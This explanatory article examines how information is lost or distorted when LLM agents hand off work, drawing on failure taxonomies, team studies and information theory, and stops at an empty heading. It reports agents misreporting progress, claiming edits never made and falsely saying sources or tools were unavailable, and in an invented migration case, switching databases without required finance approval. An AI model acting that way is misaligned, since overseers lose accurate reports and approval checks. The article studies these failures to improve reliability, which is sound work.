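# Information loss and distortion at handoffs between cooperating language-model agents

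## What agents hand to one another and how it can go wrong

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work or results from one AI agent to another. The sending agent usually writes a short message, the handoff note. The receiving agent continues from that note without seeing the full record, the log of everything the sender read, did and observed. The note can omit facts or include statements that the full record does not support. Researchers have found such faults in the logs of failed runs. These faults occur even among agents that share a goal and have no reason to mislead each other.

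### Agents and context windows

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. By itself it only produces more text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as such a model plus software that gives it tools for acting, ways of communicating, and some form of memory. The software runs the model in a loop. The model writes what to do next, such as a database query. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write its next step.

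The model itself retains nothing from one step to the next. It works only from the text that the software supplies each time, and the amount it can take in at once is limited by its context window. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), which describes a system of agents for engineering simulations, points out that the history of a long task keeps growing while the window stays the same size. Eventually the history no longer fits. Even before then, models recall the contents of a context less accurately as it fills up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this "context rot" and gives it as a reason to keep contexts small.

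One way to keep an agent's context small is to divide the task. A second agent can read dozens of files in its own context window and send back a paragraph. Anthropic's developer documentation lists three further benefits: several agents can work at the same time, each can have specialised instructions, and each can have only the tools it needs, so that an agent reviewing documents cannot change them. Sometimes the division follows the organisation's structure. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that onboards new employees has to deal with the IT department's agent about accounts and the finance department's agent about payroll. OpenAI's guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, however, recommends a split only where the next part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policies.

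### Pipelines, orchestrators and successors

In a pipeline, each agent has a fixed role and passes its product to the next. Lei and colleagues built a pipeline with three agents. The first questions an engineer until it has a complete description of the problem, the second turns the description into a step-by-step plan, and the third builds and runs the simulation. The agents pass on only files in a prescribed format, not the messages or reasoning behind them. The third agent receives the plan but not the problem description, so each step of the plan has to contain everything needed to carry it out.

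An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts, assigns each part to a subagent and assembles the results. In Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent devises a strategy and several subagents search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Each part of the task is handed off twice, first to a subagent and then back to the orchestrator. In Anthropic's software, a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator passes it a single piece of text, which must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The orchestrator gets back only the subagent's final message, and may shorten it again before answering the user. Subagents generally do not see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues note, so they are badly placed to notice a gap in their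 instructions. A developer can close that gap by using a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, but a fork also returns only its final message.

A successor takes over unfinished work. Docker's *Handoff Tool* documentation distinguishes this from delegation, in which the first agent collects a result. After a handoff, the new agent continues the conversation with the user directly. A typical example is a reception agent passing a customer to a refunds agent. In OpenAI's toolkit, as described in *Handoffs*, the successor sees the entire earlier conversation unless the developer adds a filter, such as one that removes all records of tool use. Developers can therefore choose how much to pass on. For long tasks, they have reason to pass only a short note, since a history that has filled one agent's context window would fill the successor's as well.

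### Compaction as a handoff to oneself

A single agent on a long task can also run out of room in its context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the agent's history with a summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is risky, and the explanation applies equally well to handoffs between agents. Whoever writes the summary has to predict what the next steps will require, which nobody can know yet because working out those steps is the agent's job. The agent also cannot undo the replacement. Every later step builds on the summary, so if the summary is faulty, the agent acts consistently with the fault and no error message appears.

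In both cases, a writer with the full record produces a text for a reader who has only that text. The instructions are also similar. An older compaction prompt in Anthropic's developer kit calls for the next steps and any blockers, open questions and promises made to the user, which is roughly what a person would put in a handover note at the end of a shift.

Most of the differences between compaction and a handoff make compaction the milder case. After compaction the agent normally keeps the same role, instructions and tools, while the receiver of a handoff may differ in all three. Compaction can also be partial. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way to keep the most recent turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. A handoff is safer in two ways. People can check a handoff note for errors, whereas the compacted history that OpenAI's service returns is encrypted.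 The sender may also still be available. A developer using Anthropic's software can resume many finished subagents, with their full history intact, and ask them further questions.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A shop is moving its data from an old database to a new one. An agent copies the 14 tables one after another, and once they are all in place the shop's website will switch over to the new database. The agent has to stop before the job is finished, and a successor will take over. These are the lines of the agent's full record that matter:

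```
10:05  Read the migration guide. Switch-over must wait until finance approves.
13:15  12 of 14 tables copied. Row counts match the old database.
13:31  Table "orders": 3% of rows have no currency.
13:38  Opened 20 of those rows. All date from before 2019, when the shop
       may have sold only in euros. Not confirmed.
13:52  Started copying "invoices" and "refunds". Both stopped with a timeout.
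14:00  No approval from finance so far.
```

The shop's developers want handoff notes in JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields with values. A sound note could look like this:

```
{
  "tables_done": 12,
  "tables_total": 14,
  "status": "in_progress",
  "issues": ["3% of rows in orders have no currency. Possibly euros, not confirmed."],
  "conditions": ["Do not switch over until finance approves. No approval yet."],
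  "next_steps": ["Copy invoices and refunds again. First attempt timed out."]
}
```

Four faulty notes follow. Each is identical to the sound one except for the fields in the right-hand column.

| Fault | Fields that differ from the sound note |
|---|---|
| Omission | `"issues": []` |
| Weakening | `"conditions": ["Finance would like to have a look before the switch-over."]` |
| Lost doubt | `"issues": ["3% of rows in orders have no currency. These are in euros."]` |
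| Misreport | `"tables_done": 14`, `"status": "complete"`, `"next_steps": ["Switch over once finance approves."]` |

**Omission** means that the handoff leaves out something the receiver needs. Here the successor finishes the copying, and 3% of the orders in the shop's new database have an amount but no currency. The successor could still discover this by querying the table. If the handoff had left out the condition about finance instead, the successor could not have recovered it with a query, because it is in a guide that the first agent read and the successor has no reason to open.

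Whether a note says enough also depends on who reads it. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a power cut. An agent that manages the grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "now stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. Another grid engineer might understand this from the word "stable" alone, but the second agent takes it to mean repaired and announces that residents can use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

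**Weakening** is harder to spot because the note still mentions finance, as a reviewer would expect. But the note now presents the guide's prohibition as a preference. If finance takes two days to reply and the user is in a hurry, going ahead looks reasonable to the successor.

With **lost doubt**, by contrast, a statement becomes stronger. The first agent looked at 20 rows and guessed that the currency was euros. In the note, the guess appears as a fact, and the successor writes "EUR" into every empty row. The full record does not contradict this, and the rows may well be in euros, but the note leaves out that nobody checked. Once the rows are filled in, the guessed values look exactly like the real ones, so the database no longer shows which values are uncertain.

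A **misreport** contradicts the record. The agent had finished copying 12 tables, but its note gives 14. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The agent may have counted the copies it had started, which included the last two tables, instead of the copies it had finished. Relying on the note, the successor waits only for finance's approval, then switches the shop over to a database with incomplete tables of invoices and refunds.

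In the fifth case, **the receiver ignores the note**. The first agent writes the sound note, but the successor switches over without approval. The damage is the same as if the condition had been missing or had sounded optional, so the outcome alone does not reveal which fault occurred. An investigator has to compare the full record with the note, and then the note with what the successor did. A better-written summary would help with the first four faults, but in the fifth case the note already stated the condition plainly.

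### Valid form and true content

Developers often check notes of this kind automatically against a schema, which specifies the fields a message must contain and their data types. A schema for the migration notes might require exactly those six fields, with the two table counts as whole numbers from 0 to 14, the status as "in_progress", "blocked" or "complete", and the other three fields as lists of text.

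All four faulty notes pass the schema check. In the omission, `issues` is an empty list, which the schema accepts. The weakened condition and the overconfident statement about euros are both text in fields that require text. In the misreport, 14 is a whole number in the permitted range and "complete" is one of the three permitted values. The sound note also passes, including in the case where the successor later ignores it.

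The check cannot do better because it cannot consult the agent's record or the new database. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the most common schema language for JSON, specifies that validation must depend only on the schema and the message. The draft mentions that a separate scheme could consult outside data, but places this beyond the scope of the standard.

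Some services also make it nearly impossible for a model to produce a message in the wrong form. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method. A model writes its output in small pieces of text, and before each piece the software works out which pieces the schema allows next and blocks the rest. In the migration note, the software would block a word after `"tables_done":`, where only a number is allowed, but it would accept either 12 or 14. OpenAI warns that the values in a correctly formed message may still be wrong.

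A stricter schema helps a little. The developers could require at least one entry under `issues`, or add a `finance_approved` field that must be true or false. With that field, the sender could no longer leave out the approval, but it could still write `true` when finance had not approved. Required fields may even encourage fabrication. OpenAI's current guide warns that a model always tries to fit the schema and may make up values when its input does not suit the fields.

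The developers could also write a program that checks whether the fields agree with one another. According to the JSON Schema project's guide, complex data will probably need a second check, on meaning, because a schema cannot express every relation between fields. Such a program would reject a note with 12 tables out of 14 and the status "complete". It would accept the misreport, because 14 out of 14 agrees with "complete". To catch the misreport, a program would have to count the tables in the new database or read the lines from 13:15 and 13:52 in the first agent's record.

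## What studies of failed runs blame on communication between agents

The faults in the migration example are easy to find because the full record is six lines long. The logs of real multi-agent runs, or traces, studied in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The paper introduces a common list of the ways teams of agents fail, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies build on.

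### How the Berkeley group built its list

Experts read 150 traces from five systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing software. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. In the AG2 traces, agents solve mathematics problems.

The readers labelled whatever they saw going wrong, without a prior list of expected failures. They compared each new label with the earlier ones and continued until further traces added nothing new, which took each reader more than 20 hours. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories. "Specification issues" include breaking the task's requirements and repeating steps already done. "Task verification" covers stopping too early and checking results badly. The third, "inter-agent misalignment", is the one that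 concerns communication.

Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, to see whether they would apply the labels in the same way. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who almost always answered "absent" would usually agree even if neither could recognize the failure modes.

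On the first five traces, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators rewrote definitions, split some modes and merged others, then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 matches the average of those last two rounds, which covered ten traces in total. That is good evidence that the common modes are clearly defined, but ten traces can show very little about rare ones.

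The final dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven systems, and OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of them. The researchers gave o1 the definitions and some worked examples, then compared its labels with the experts' on the last round of traces. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it found.

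The agents ran on Claude, Qwen, CodeLlama and other models of the GPT-4o generation. The frequencies below describe systems from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Six ways for agents to fall out of step

Inter-agent misalignment makes up 32.3% of the labelled failures in the full dataset and 36.9% in a subset of 210 traces. The table gives the share of each mode in the subset.

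| Mode | What happens | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its own reasoning called for | 13.98% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption when it could have asked | 11.65% |
| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the goal | 7.15% |
| Conversation reset | The exchange starts over unexpectedly | 2.33% |
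| Information withholding | An agent has important information and does not pass it on | 1.66% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 0.17% |

These are shares of failures, and one trace can contain several. They do not measure how likely a handoff is to fail, because nobody counted the successful ones. The category also includes failures that don't require a second agent. The largest of its six modes, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, can occur when an agent works alone. Withholding information, the mode closest to omission, accounts for only 0.85% of failures in the full dataset.

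The study's example of withholding comes from AppWorld. A supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in to the phone app and gives it a password and an email address as the username. The phone agent opens the app's documentation, which describes the username as the account's phone number. It tries the email address anyway, and the app rejects the login as "Invalid credentials". The phone agent then tells the supervisor that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right ones, without mentioning that the username has to be a phone number. The supervisor does not ask what was wrong with the login, the attempts keep failing, and the agents fail the task.

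The phone agent's message contains nothing false and would pass a schema check. But the phone agent never passed on the one fact in its context that would have solved the problem, and the supervisor could probably have supplied a phone number as easily as an email address. Cemri and colleagues classify the case as withholding, though they note that the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification. A reader could equally well classify it as a reasoning-action mismatch, since the phone agent had the correct rule in its context and acted against it.

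### Why a small percentage does not make omission rare

The share of failures attributed to withholding has fallen with each version of the study that has available figures. The March figures can be compared with those from April 2025 because the April version still includes a chart of them.

| Version | Traces or tasks | Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | More than 150, from five systems | 31.4% | 6.0% |
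| April 2025 | More than 200, from seven systems | 36.9% | 1.7% |
| October 2025 (final) | 1,642, from seven systems | 32.3% | 0.85% |

The categories changed as well. A workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan, Cemri and colleagues, 2025), had 18 modes in four categories and four annotators. The conference abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives the number of annotated traces as "1000+", fewer than the final count. Anyone quoting a percentage from MAST therefore needs to say which version it comes from. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the April percentages, although it appeared eight months after the final version.

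Between March and October, the researchers added systems and had a model do most of the labelling, and either change could have lowered the share of withholding. The counts are also small. The April shares fit a total of 601 labels, which would mean ten for withholding and one for ignored input, so a few different decisions by the annotators would have changed either share considerably.

A more basic reason for caution is that withheld information is harder to spot than a repeated step, which is visible in the trace. To label withholding, an annotator has to notice a fact in one agent's part of the trace, realise that another agent needed it, and establish that it never arrived. This was fairly easy in the phone case because the agent had opened the documentation just before it sent its message. If it had done so 10,000 lines earlier, both an expert and o1 could have missed the connection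 and recorded only the failed logins.

Even an annotator who notices the gap may give it another label. Cemri and colleagues note that a receiver may lack information because the sender withheld it, the receiver ignored it, the context had grown too long, or the system lost part of the conversation. MAST classifies lost conversation history as a specification issue, so a fact that disappears in compaction does not count towards inter-agent misalignment. The group found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms, and warns that an automated annotator may confuse their causes. It also gives different labels to two of its worked examples, both of which involve an agent that does not report a solution.

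Suppose the note in the migration example had left out finance's approval and the successor had switched the shop over. Someone reading the trace from the end would find an agent breaking a task requirement, which is a specification issue in MAST. The weakened condition would probably get the same label. MAST has no obvious label for the guess about euros that turned into a fact. It also has no mode specifically for false reports, although one of its worked examples is an agent that claims an edit it never made.

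Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures among forecasting agents and tries to classify them using MAST. One, in which the agents anchored on a midpoint, fitted no single mode. The paper gives mode 2.4 as the closest match and describes it as agents interpreting the same target differently, but mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in debates among agents, allows several labels per failure because causes interact. This represents mixed cases more accurately, but someone still has to notice what is missing. Experiments that plant known facts and count how many survive a handoff avoid this problem.

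### Do agents misjudge what others need to know?

Cemri and colleagues argue from these cases that better message formats and communication protocols will often not be enough, a stronger conclusion than the percentages alone would support. The agents they studied could already write to each other in ordinary language, and the phone agent could have added a sentence about phone numbers without any change of format. On this view, the agents lacked "social reasoning", the ability to work out what a partner knows and what it still needs.

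The phone case fits this explanation, but also a rival one. If the system had required the phone agent to attach the relevant documentation to every error report, the supervisor would have seen the rule whether or not the phone agent understood its importance. But a developer would have to think of such a requirement in advance.

The group's interventions do not settle whether this claim is right. In ChatDev, clearer descriptions of each agent's role raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check of the finished program against the overall aims of the task raised it by 15.6 points. Because the underlying model, GPT-4o, stayed the same, these gains are decent evidence that system design matters, though many tasks still failed. But neither change introduced a new message format or made the agents better at judging what information their partners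 had. A test of the claim would have to vary those two things separately.

The study's claims are also in some tension. It argues that many failures come from how a team is organised rather than from the limits of individual agents, but poor social reasoning sounds like a limit of individual agents. It also lists communication protocols among the things reliable systems would need, along with changes to organisation, context management and verification, so the defensible claim is that a format alone will not fix everything.

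Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, checked this more directly by re-examining the published traces with inter-agent labels to see how many really show one agent misjudging another. Of the 423 traces in their initial inventory, they set aside 258, all from AG2, because the second "agent" there only executes code and has no beliefs or intentions for a partner to misjudge. A large part of MAST's headline figure for misalignment between agents therefore comes from systems where only one side thinks.

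They coded 242 traces from the other systems, including additional MetaGPT runs outside the inventory. To count as a clear case, a trace had to show an agent acting without taking into account a partner's identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge. It also had to contain enough evidence to identify a better action and to allow a question with a reasonably clear answer. In one clear case, a programming agent wrote the hour of a scheduled job in hours and minutes, but the scheduler needs a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent then tested the schedule without checking the format.

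Only 39 of the 242 traces, or 16%, met all the conditions. Another 21 were ambiguous. The criteria are strict because Ishfaq and Melo wanted to turn the traces into test questions, so some real misjudgements will have been excluded for lacking a clear answer. The proportion varied widely. Among MetaGPT runs with GPT-4o, 28 of 53 qualified, but none of the 86 with CodeLlama did. Misjudging a partner does cause failures, and often does in some systems, but the labels do not support treating it as the general explanation for inter-agent misalignment.

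### Teams in which each agent holds different documents

MAST's annotators had to infer from the trace what each agent knew. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by deciding beforehand what information each agent would start with. They ran each agent in an isolated container with its own documents, tools and passwords. The agents shared no files and could communicate only by sending messages, using a directory that showed each agent which others it could contact. Because the researchers had placed the documents, they could check a statement such as "this file was not provided" against what each agent held.

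The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. The agents cooperate in 374 of the scenarios, on work such as legal tasks and customer records, and compete in some of the others, for example as buyer and seller. The models were much newer than MAST's: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6. From the traces, the researchers derived 20 failure modes in four categories: how agents find and use each other, whether they understand the situation the same way, whether they check claims, and how they behave. Software first tagged the traces, and people verified the tags that mattered most. The researchers say that they may have missed failures and that their results show which failures occur, not how often, so the study cannot improve on MAST's percentages.

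It does show that information still goes missing between agents even when they have no incentive to withhold it. In one customer-records scenario, a coordinator asked a legal specialist whether a discount had an approved review. The specialist replied that it did, with price protection limited to 12 months and a renewal cap of 7%. The information was lost at the second of two handoffs, when the coordinator did not pass this reply on to the agent responsible for the customer's record. The final record lacked both the terms and the evidence for them. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this omission as "delegation without integration", which again shows how much the label depends on the taxonomy.

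Often, though, information was missing because the lead agent, which assembles the final document, had not asked for it. In an antitrust case, a lead agent listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided" when two colleagues in the directory had them. It had contacted none of its three colleagues. The researchers call this "confident false missing". Whether a lead agent got in touch depended mostly on the wording of the task. Agents tended to write to a colleague only when the instructions named the documents that the colleague held. In one exception, a lead agent noticed that its assignment mentioned eight source documents but it had only four, and asked a colleague about the rest.

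This changes MAST's account, in which the term "withholding" puts the fault with the sender. A sender cannot supply information that it does not know anyone needs. Some lead agents asked for information but did not wait for it. In another run of the antitrust scenario, the lead filed its memorandum before the specialist who held the expert's report could deliver an assessment. Early filing became more common as teams grew.

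The study also identifies a failure mode that MAST lacks, "scope distortion", in which an agent passes on a task but drops, narrows or broadens a limit that came with it, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. Omitting finance's condition and weakening it, as in the migration example, are both scope distortion.

Receiving agents did little to catch any of this. They sometimes redid a colleague's calculation, but the researchers found no run in which an agent checked a colleague's factual claim against a source. In one scenario, the only agent with web access reported that it had none, because its built-in tool for fetching pages had been refused twice. It never tried the command line, which worked for a different agent in the same role. The team scored zero. The agent apparently believed its false report, but a mistake like this can make a task fail just as a lie can.

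In many other cases, the problem barely lowered the score. The antitrust memorandum with the "missing" report received 0.75 out of 1, and a zoning report whose lead agent never asked its only colleague for the text of the ordinance received 0.91. A long and mostly sound document can score well even when it omits an important source. Researchers who select only low-scoring runs for labelling will therefore miss some omissions.

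The newer study partly supports Cemri and colleagues on message formats. The content of the messages affected the results, but replacing a standard agent-to-agent protocol with a direct relay made no systematic difference. Unlike a protocol that delivers text, a message format can require the sender to state certain facts. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend such a format, with fields for what an agent can do, where its information comes from and what it may disclose. They prefer this to rewording the agents' instructions.

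## Why a summary loses information and when dividing the work still pays

Many of the failures in these studies look avoidable. But even a careful sender usually has to leave something out when condensing a long record into a short note, and information theory limits how much the note can carry. That limit is a reason to give the whole job to one agent. In practice, though, a single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows, so on a long enough task a chain of agents can do better despite the loss at each handoff.

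### The data processing inequality

Let Y be something the receiver needs to know, H the sender's full record and M the handoff note. The mutual information I(Y;H) measures how much the record reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the sender writes the note from the record alone, then

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;H)

By the data processing inequality, a note cannot contain more information about Y than the record it came from, however skilled the sender is.

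The size of the loss follows from adding up the information in the record and the note together, in two different orders:

I(Y;H) + I(Y;M|H) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;H|M)

The bar means "given". I(Y;M|H) is what the note adds for someone who already has the record. That is zero, because the sender had no other source. Rearranging the rest gives

I(Y;H) − I(Y;M) = I(Y;H|M)

So the loss is whatever a reader of the note could still learn about Y by opening the record.

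Suppose a server has one of four equally likely faults, two in its network connection and two on its disk. The log identifies the fault, so I(Y;H) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The sender writes a note saying only that the fault is on the disk. This rules out half the possibilities, so I(Y;M) is 1 bit, and the remaining bit, I(Y;H|M), is lost. An agent with the log can always repair the right fault, but one with only the note must guess between the two disk faults and will be right half the time.

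A short note can keep everything that matters. If the sender had named the fault, it could have left out the rest of the log without affecting this repair. The loss depends on which Y the receiver turns out to need. In the migration example, "12 of 14 tables" records how many tables are done but omits finance's approval.

The inequality also assumes an ideal reader. If a sender always wrote "network" for disk faults and "disk" for network faults, its notes would still carry a full bit of information, because a reader who knew about the swap could reverse it. A real receiver, unaware of the swap, would repair the wrong part. Mutual information therefore measures omission better than it measures misreporting.

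### The summary comes before the question

The writer of a summary has to guess what later steps will need. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KVMEM* that two different histories can produce the same summary, and that if a later question depends on the difference between them, nobody can answer it from the summary alone.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, show how to calculate this. They compare compaction to a standard computer science problem in which one party holds some data and sends a single message to another, who then receives a question and must answer it from the message without writing back. They prove that the shortest summary needed to answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message in the matching communication problem. Mathematicians have already worked out that length for many kinds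 of question.

In one of their examples, an agent scans a software project and records which outside packages it uses. Later, a user asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to identify every package the project uses. For N packages out of U possible ones, that takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits. In a hypothetical case with 100 packages out of a million, the minimum is about 1,330 bits, while a plain list of identifiers takes about 2,000, so even a perfect summary could save only about a third. If the agent had known which one package the user would ask about, a single bit would have been enough.

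These minimum lengths apply to any model, but a real model may do much worse. Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, on a list of 15,000 web addresses, which came to about 500,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). They told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses that were on the list. In three runs, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

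The summaries were under 2,000 characters and mostly described what kinds of address the list contained. Their length explains only part of the failure. A Bloom filter of the same size, a compact data structure designed for such questions, would have got about a third wrong, and the theoretical minimum at that size is about a quarter. The test does not show that compaction loses this much in ordinary work, because it covers one service and one kind of question, and thousands of arbitrary strings are an unusually bad fit for a prose summary.

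An agent could avoid the problem by rereading the full history for every question and writing a new summary. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore keep the old summary and later summarise that, which can only lose more information. The minimum lengths apply only to a single one-way message, so they don't hold if the receiver can still question the sender.

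### The case for a single agent

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to teams. Suppose one agent reads all the material and writes a message, and a second agent answers from that message. A single agent with the same material could write the same message and then follow the second agent's method, so it would be right exactly as often. Since it could also use the material in other ways, its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the team's.

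Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general version in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. It covers teams with any number of agents, as long as messages never travel in a circle. If no new information enters from outside, such a team cannot do better than an ideal decision maker that sees everything the agents saw. They also show that when a decision maker must give probabilities and is scored with a logarithmic penalty, reading M instead of H adds I(Y;H|M) to the penalty. In the server example, the log's reader gives the true fault a probability of 1 and the note's reader gives it 1/2, so the extra penalty is log₂ 2, the same 1 bit as before.

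On this account, a critic that rereads the planner's text adds no information for an ideal decision maker who has already seen that text. An agent that runs a test or queries a database does add information, but a single agent with the same result would do at least as well as the team. This comparison assumes that the single agent has everything the team has, which may be impossible when different agents start with different documents.

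Tran and Kiela also compared real systems, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required several facts in sequence, and the models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the team most like a chain of handoffs, a planner split the question into steps, a series of workers each passed on a result, and a last agent wrote the answer. The single agent averaged 41.8% with 1,000 thinking tokens and 42.6% with 10,000, while this team averaged 37.9% and 38.7%. The single agent did clearly worse only when the cap was 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

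The other teams' results suggest that splitting the question lowered scores. With 10,000 tokens, the three designs that gave the whole question to several agents scored between 42.0% and 42.3%, almost the same as the single agent. The two designs that split it into parts scored 38.7% and 39.9%. Information lost between the parts could explain the lower scores, but so could a planner that divides the question badly.

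The chain did lose some correct answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the chain got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only the chain got right, so an answer can also get lost within one agent's reasoning.

### What the argument assumes about long contexts

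Tran and Kiela state that their proof depends on "perfect context utilization", meaning that the agent uses a long context as well as the information in it allows. Ao and colleagues likewise assume an ideal decision maker with no limit on what it can take in. If a real agent in effect works from a degraded version of the record, the inequality does not rank that version against the note, and a good note may be more useful than the complete record.

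To test this, Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the chain. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the chain was clearly better. Masking tokens also put the chain ahead at the highest level, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not. So a single agent's advantage depends on how well it can use its context, but random tokens don't closely resemble the ordinary growth of an agent's history.

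In its review of earlier long-context tests, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that models generally make effective use of much less than their advertised context window. The effect of length varies with the task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave the small model gpt-oss-20b the same 100 arithmetic problems behind increasing amounts of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% up to 63,000 tokens. But an instruction at the start asked for a final line in a particular format, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. In 47 of the 51 responses without that line, the number was still right. An agent that keeps its whole history can therefore still lose track of a requirement.

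### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen combine the cost of long contexts and the cost of handoffs in one model. A task is a chain of L steps and succeeds only if every step does. Let ε(c) be the probability that a step fails when the context holds c tokens. The failure curve is

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

When g is small, it is almost equal to the failure probability. We use the logarithm so that we can add the values of g for all the steps. If they sum to G, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

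A single agent starts with a task description of c₀ tokens and adds k tokens per step, so its context holds c₀ + kt tokens at step t. In the simplest divided system, each step goes to a new agent. Each agent after the first receives the task description and a summary of s tokens, so its context holds c₀ + s + k tokens. Each handoff also adds a handoff tax h, the extra failure caused by starting from a summary, after allowing for the shorter context.

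At step t, the single agent's longer context costs it

a(t) = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

more than a new agent would pay. Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. The divided system makes L − 1 handoffs, so it wins if a(2) + a(3) + … + a(L) is greater than (L − 1)h.

If the failure curve is a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, then a(t) = λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding this up from step 2 to step L turns the condition into

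λkL(L − 1)/2 − λs(L − 1) > (L − 1)h

and dividing by L − 1 and solving for L gives

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

The paper illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, a summary has 300, h is 0.02, and g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers because they seemed plausible and did not measure them. They give

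2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

so a single agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and a chain of one-step agents is better from 22. The table shows the chance of completing the whole ledger correctly, calculated from the same numbers.

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
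| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |

Near the crossover, choosing between a single agent and a chain of one-step agents makes little difference, but how often the agents hand off matters much more. Starting a new agent for every transaction incurs the handoff tax too often, while keeping the same agent for too long lets the attention tax grow. For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is √(2h/(λk)), here about 4.5. With five-step agents, dividing the work is already better at eight transactions, so the figure of 22 applies only to one-step agents.

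If failures do not rise with context length, λ is zero, and handoffs lose information without preventing any failures. A single agent is then at least as good at any length. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion under their own assumption, so their proof is compatible with this model. Which one describes a given system depends on how steeply its failures rise with context length.

The handoff tax is a different quantity from the information loss I(Y;H|M). A note can leave out thousands of bits without any tax if no later step needs them, but losing one bit that is needed can ruin the task. Anchan and Sen discuss an extreme case in which Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a million-step disk puzzle without an error, with a new agent for each step. At that length, the tax has to be about one in a million or less. This was possible because each handoff gave the exact position of every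 disk rather than a summary of the moves so far.

### The ledger experiment

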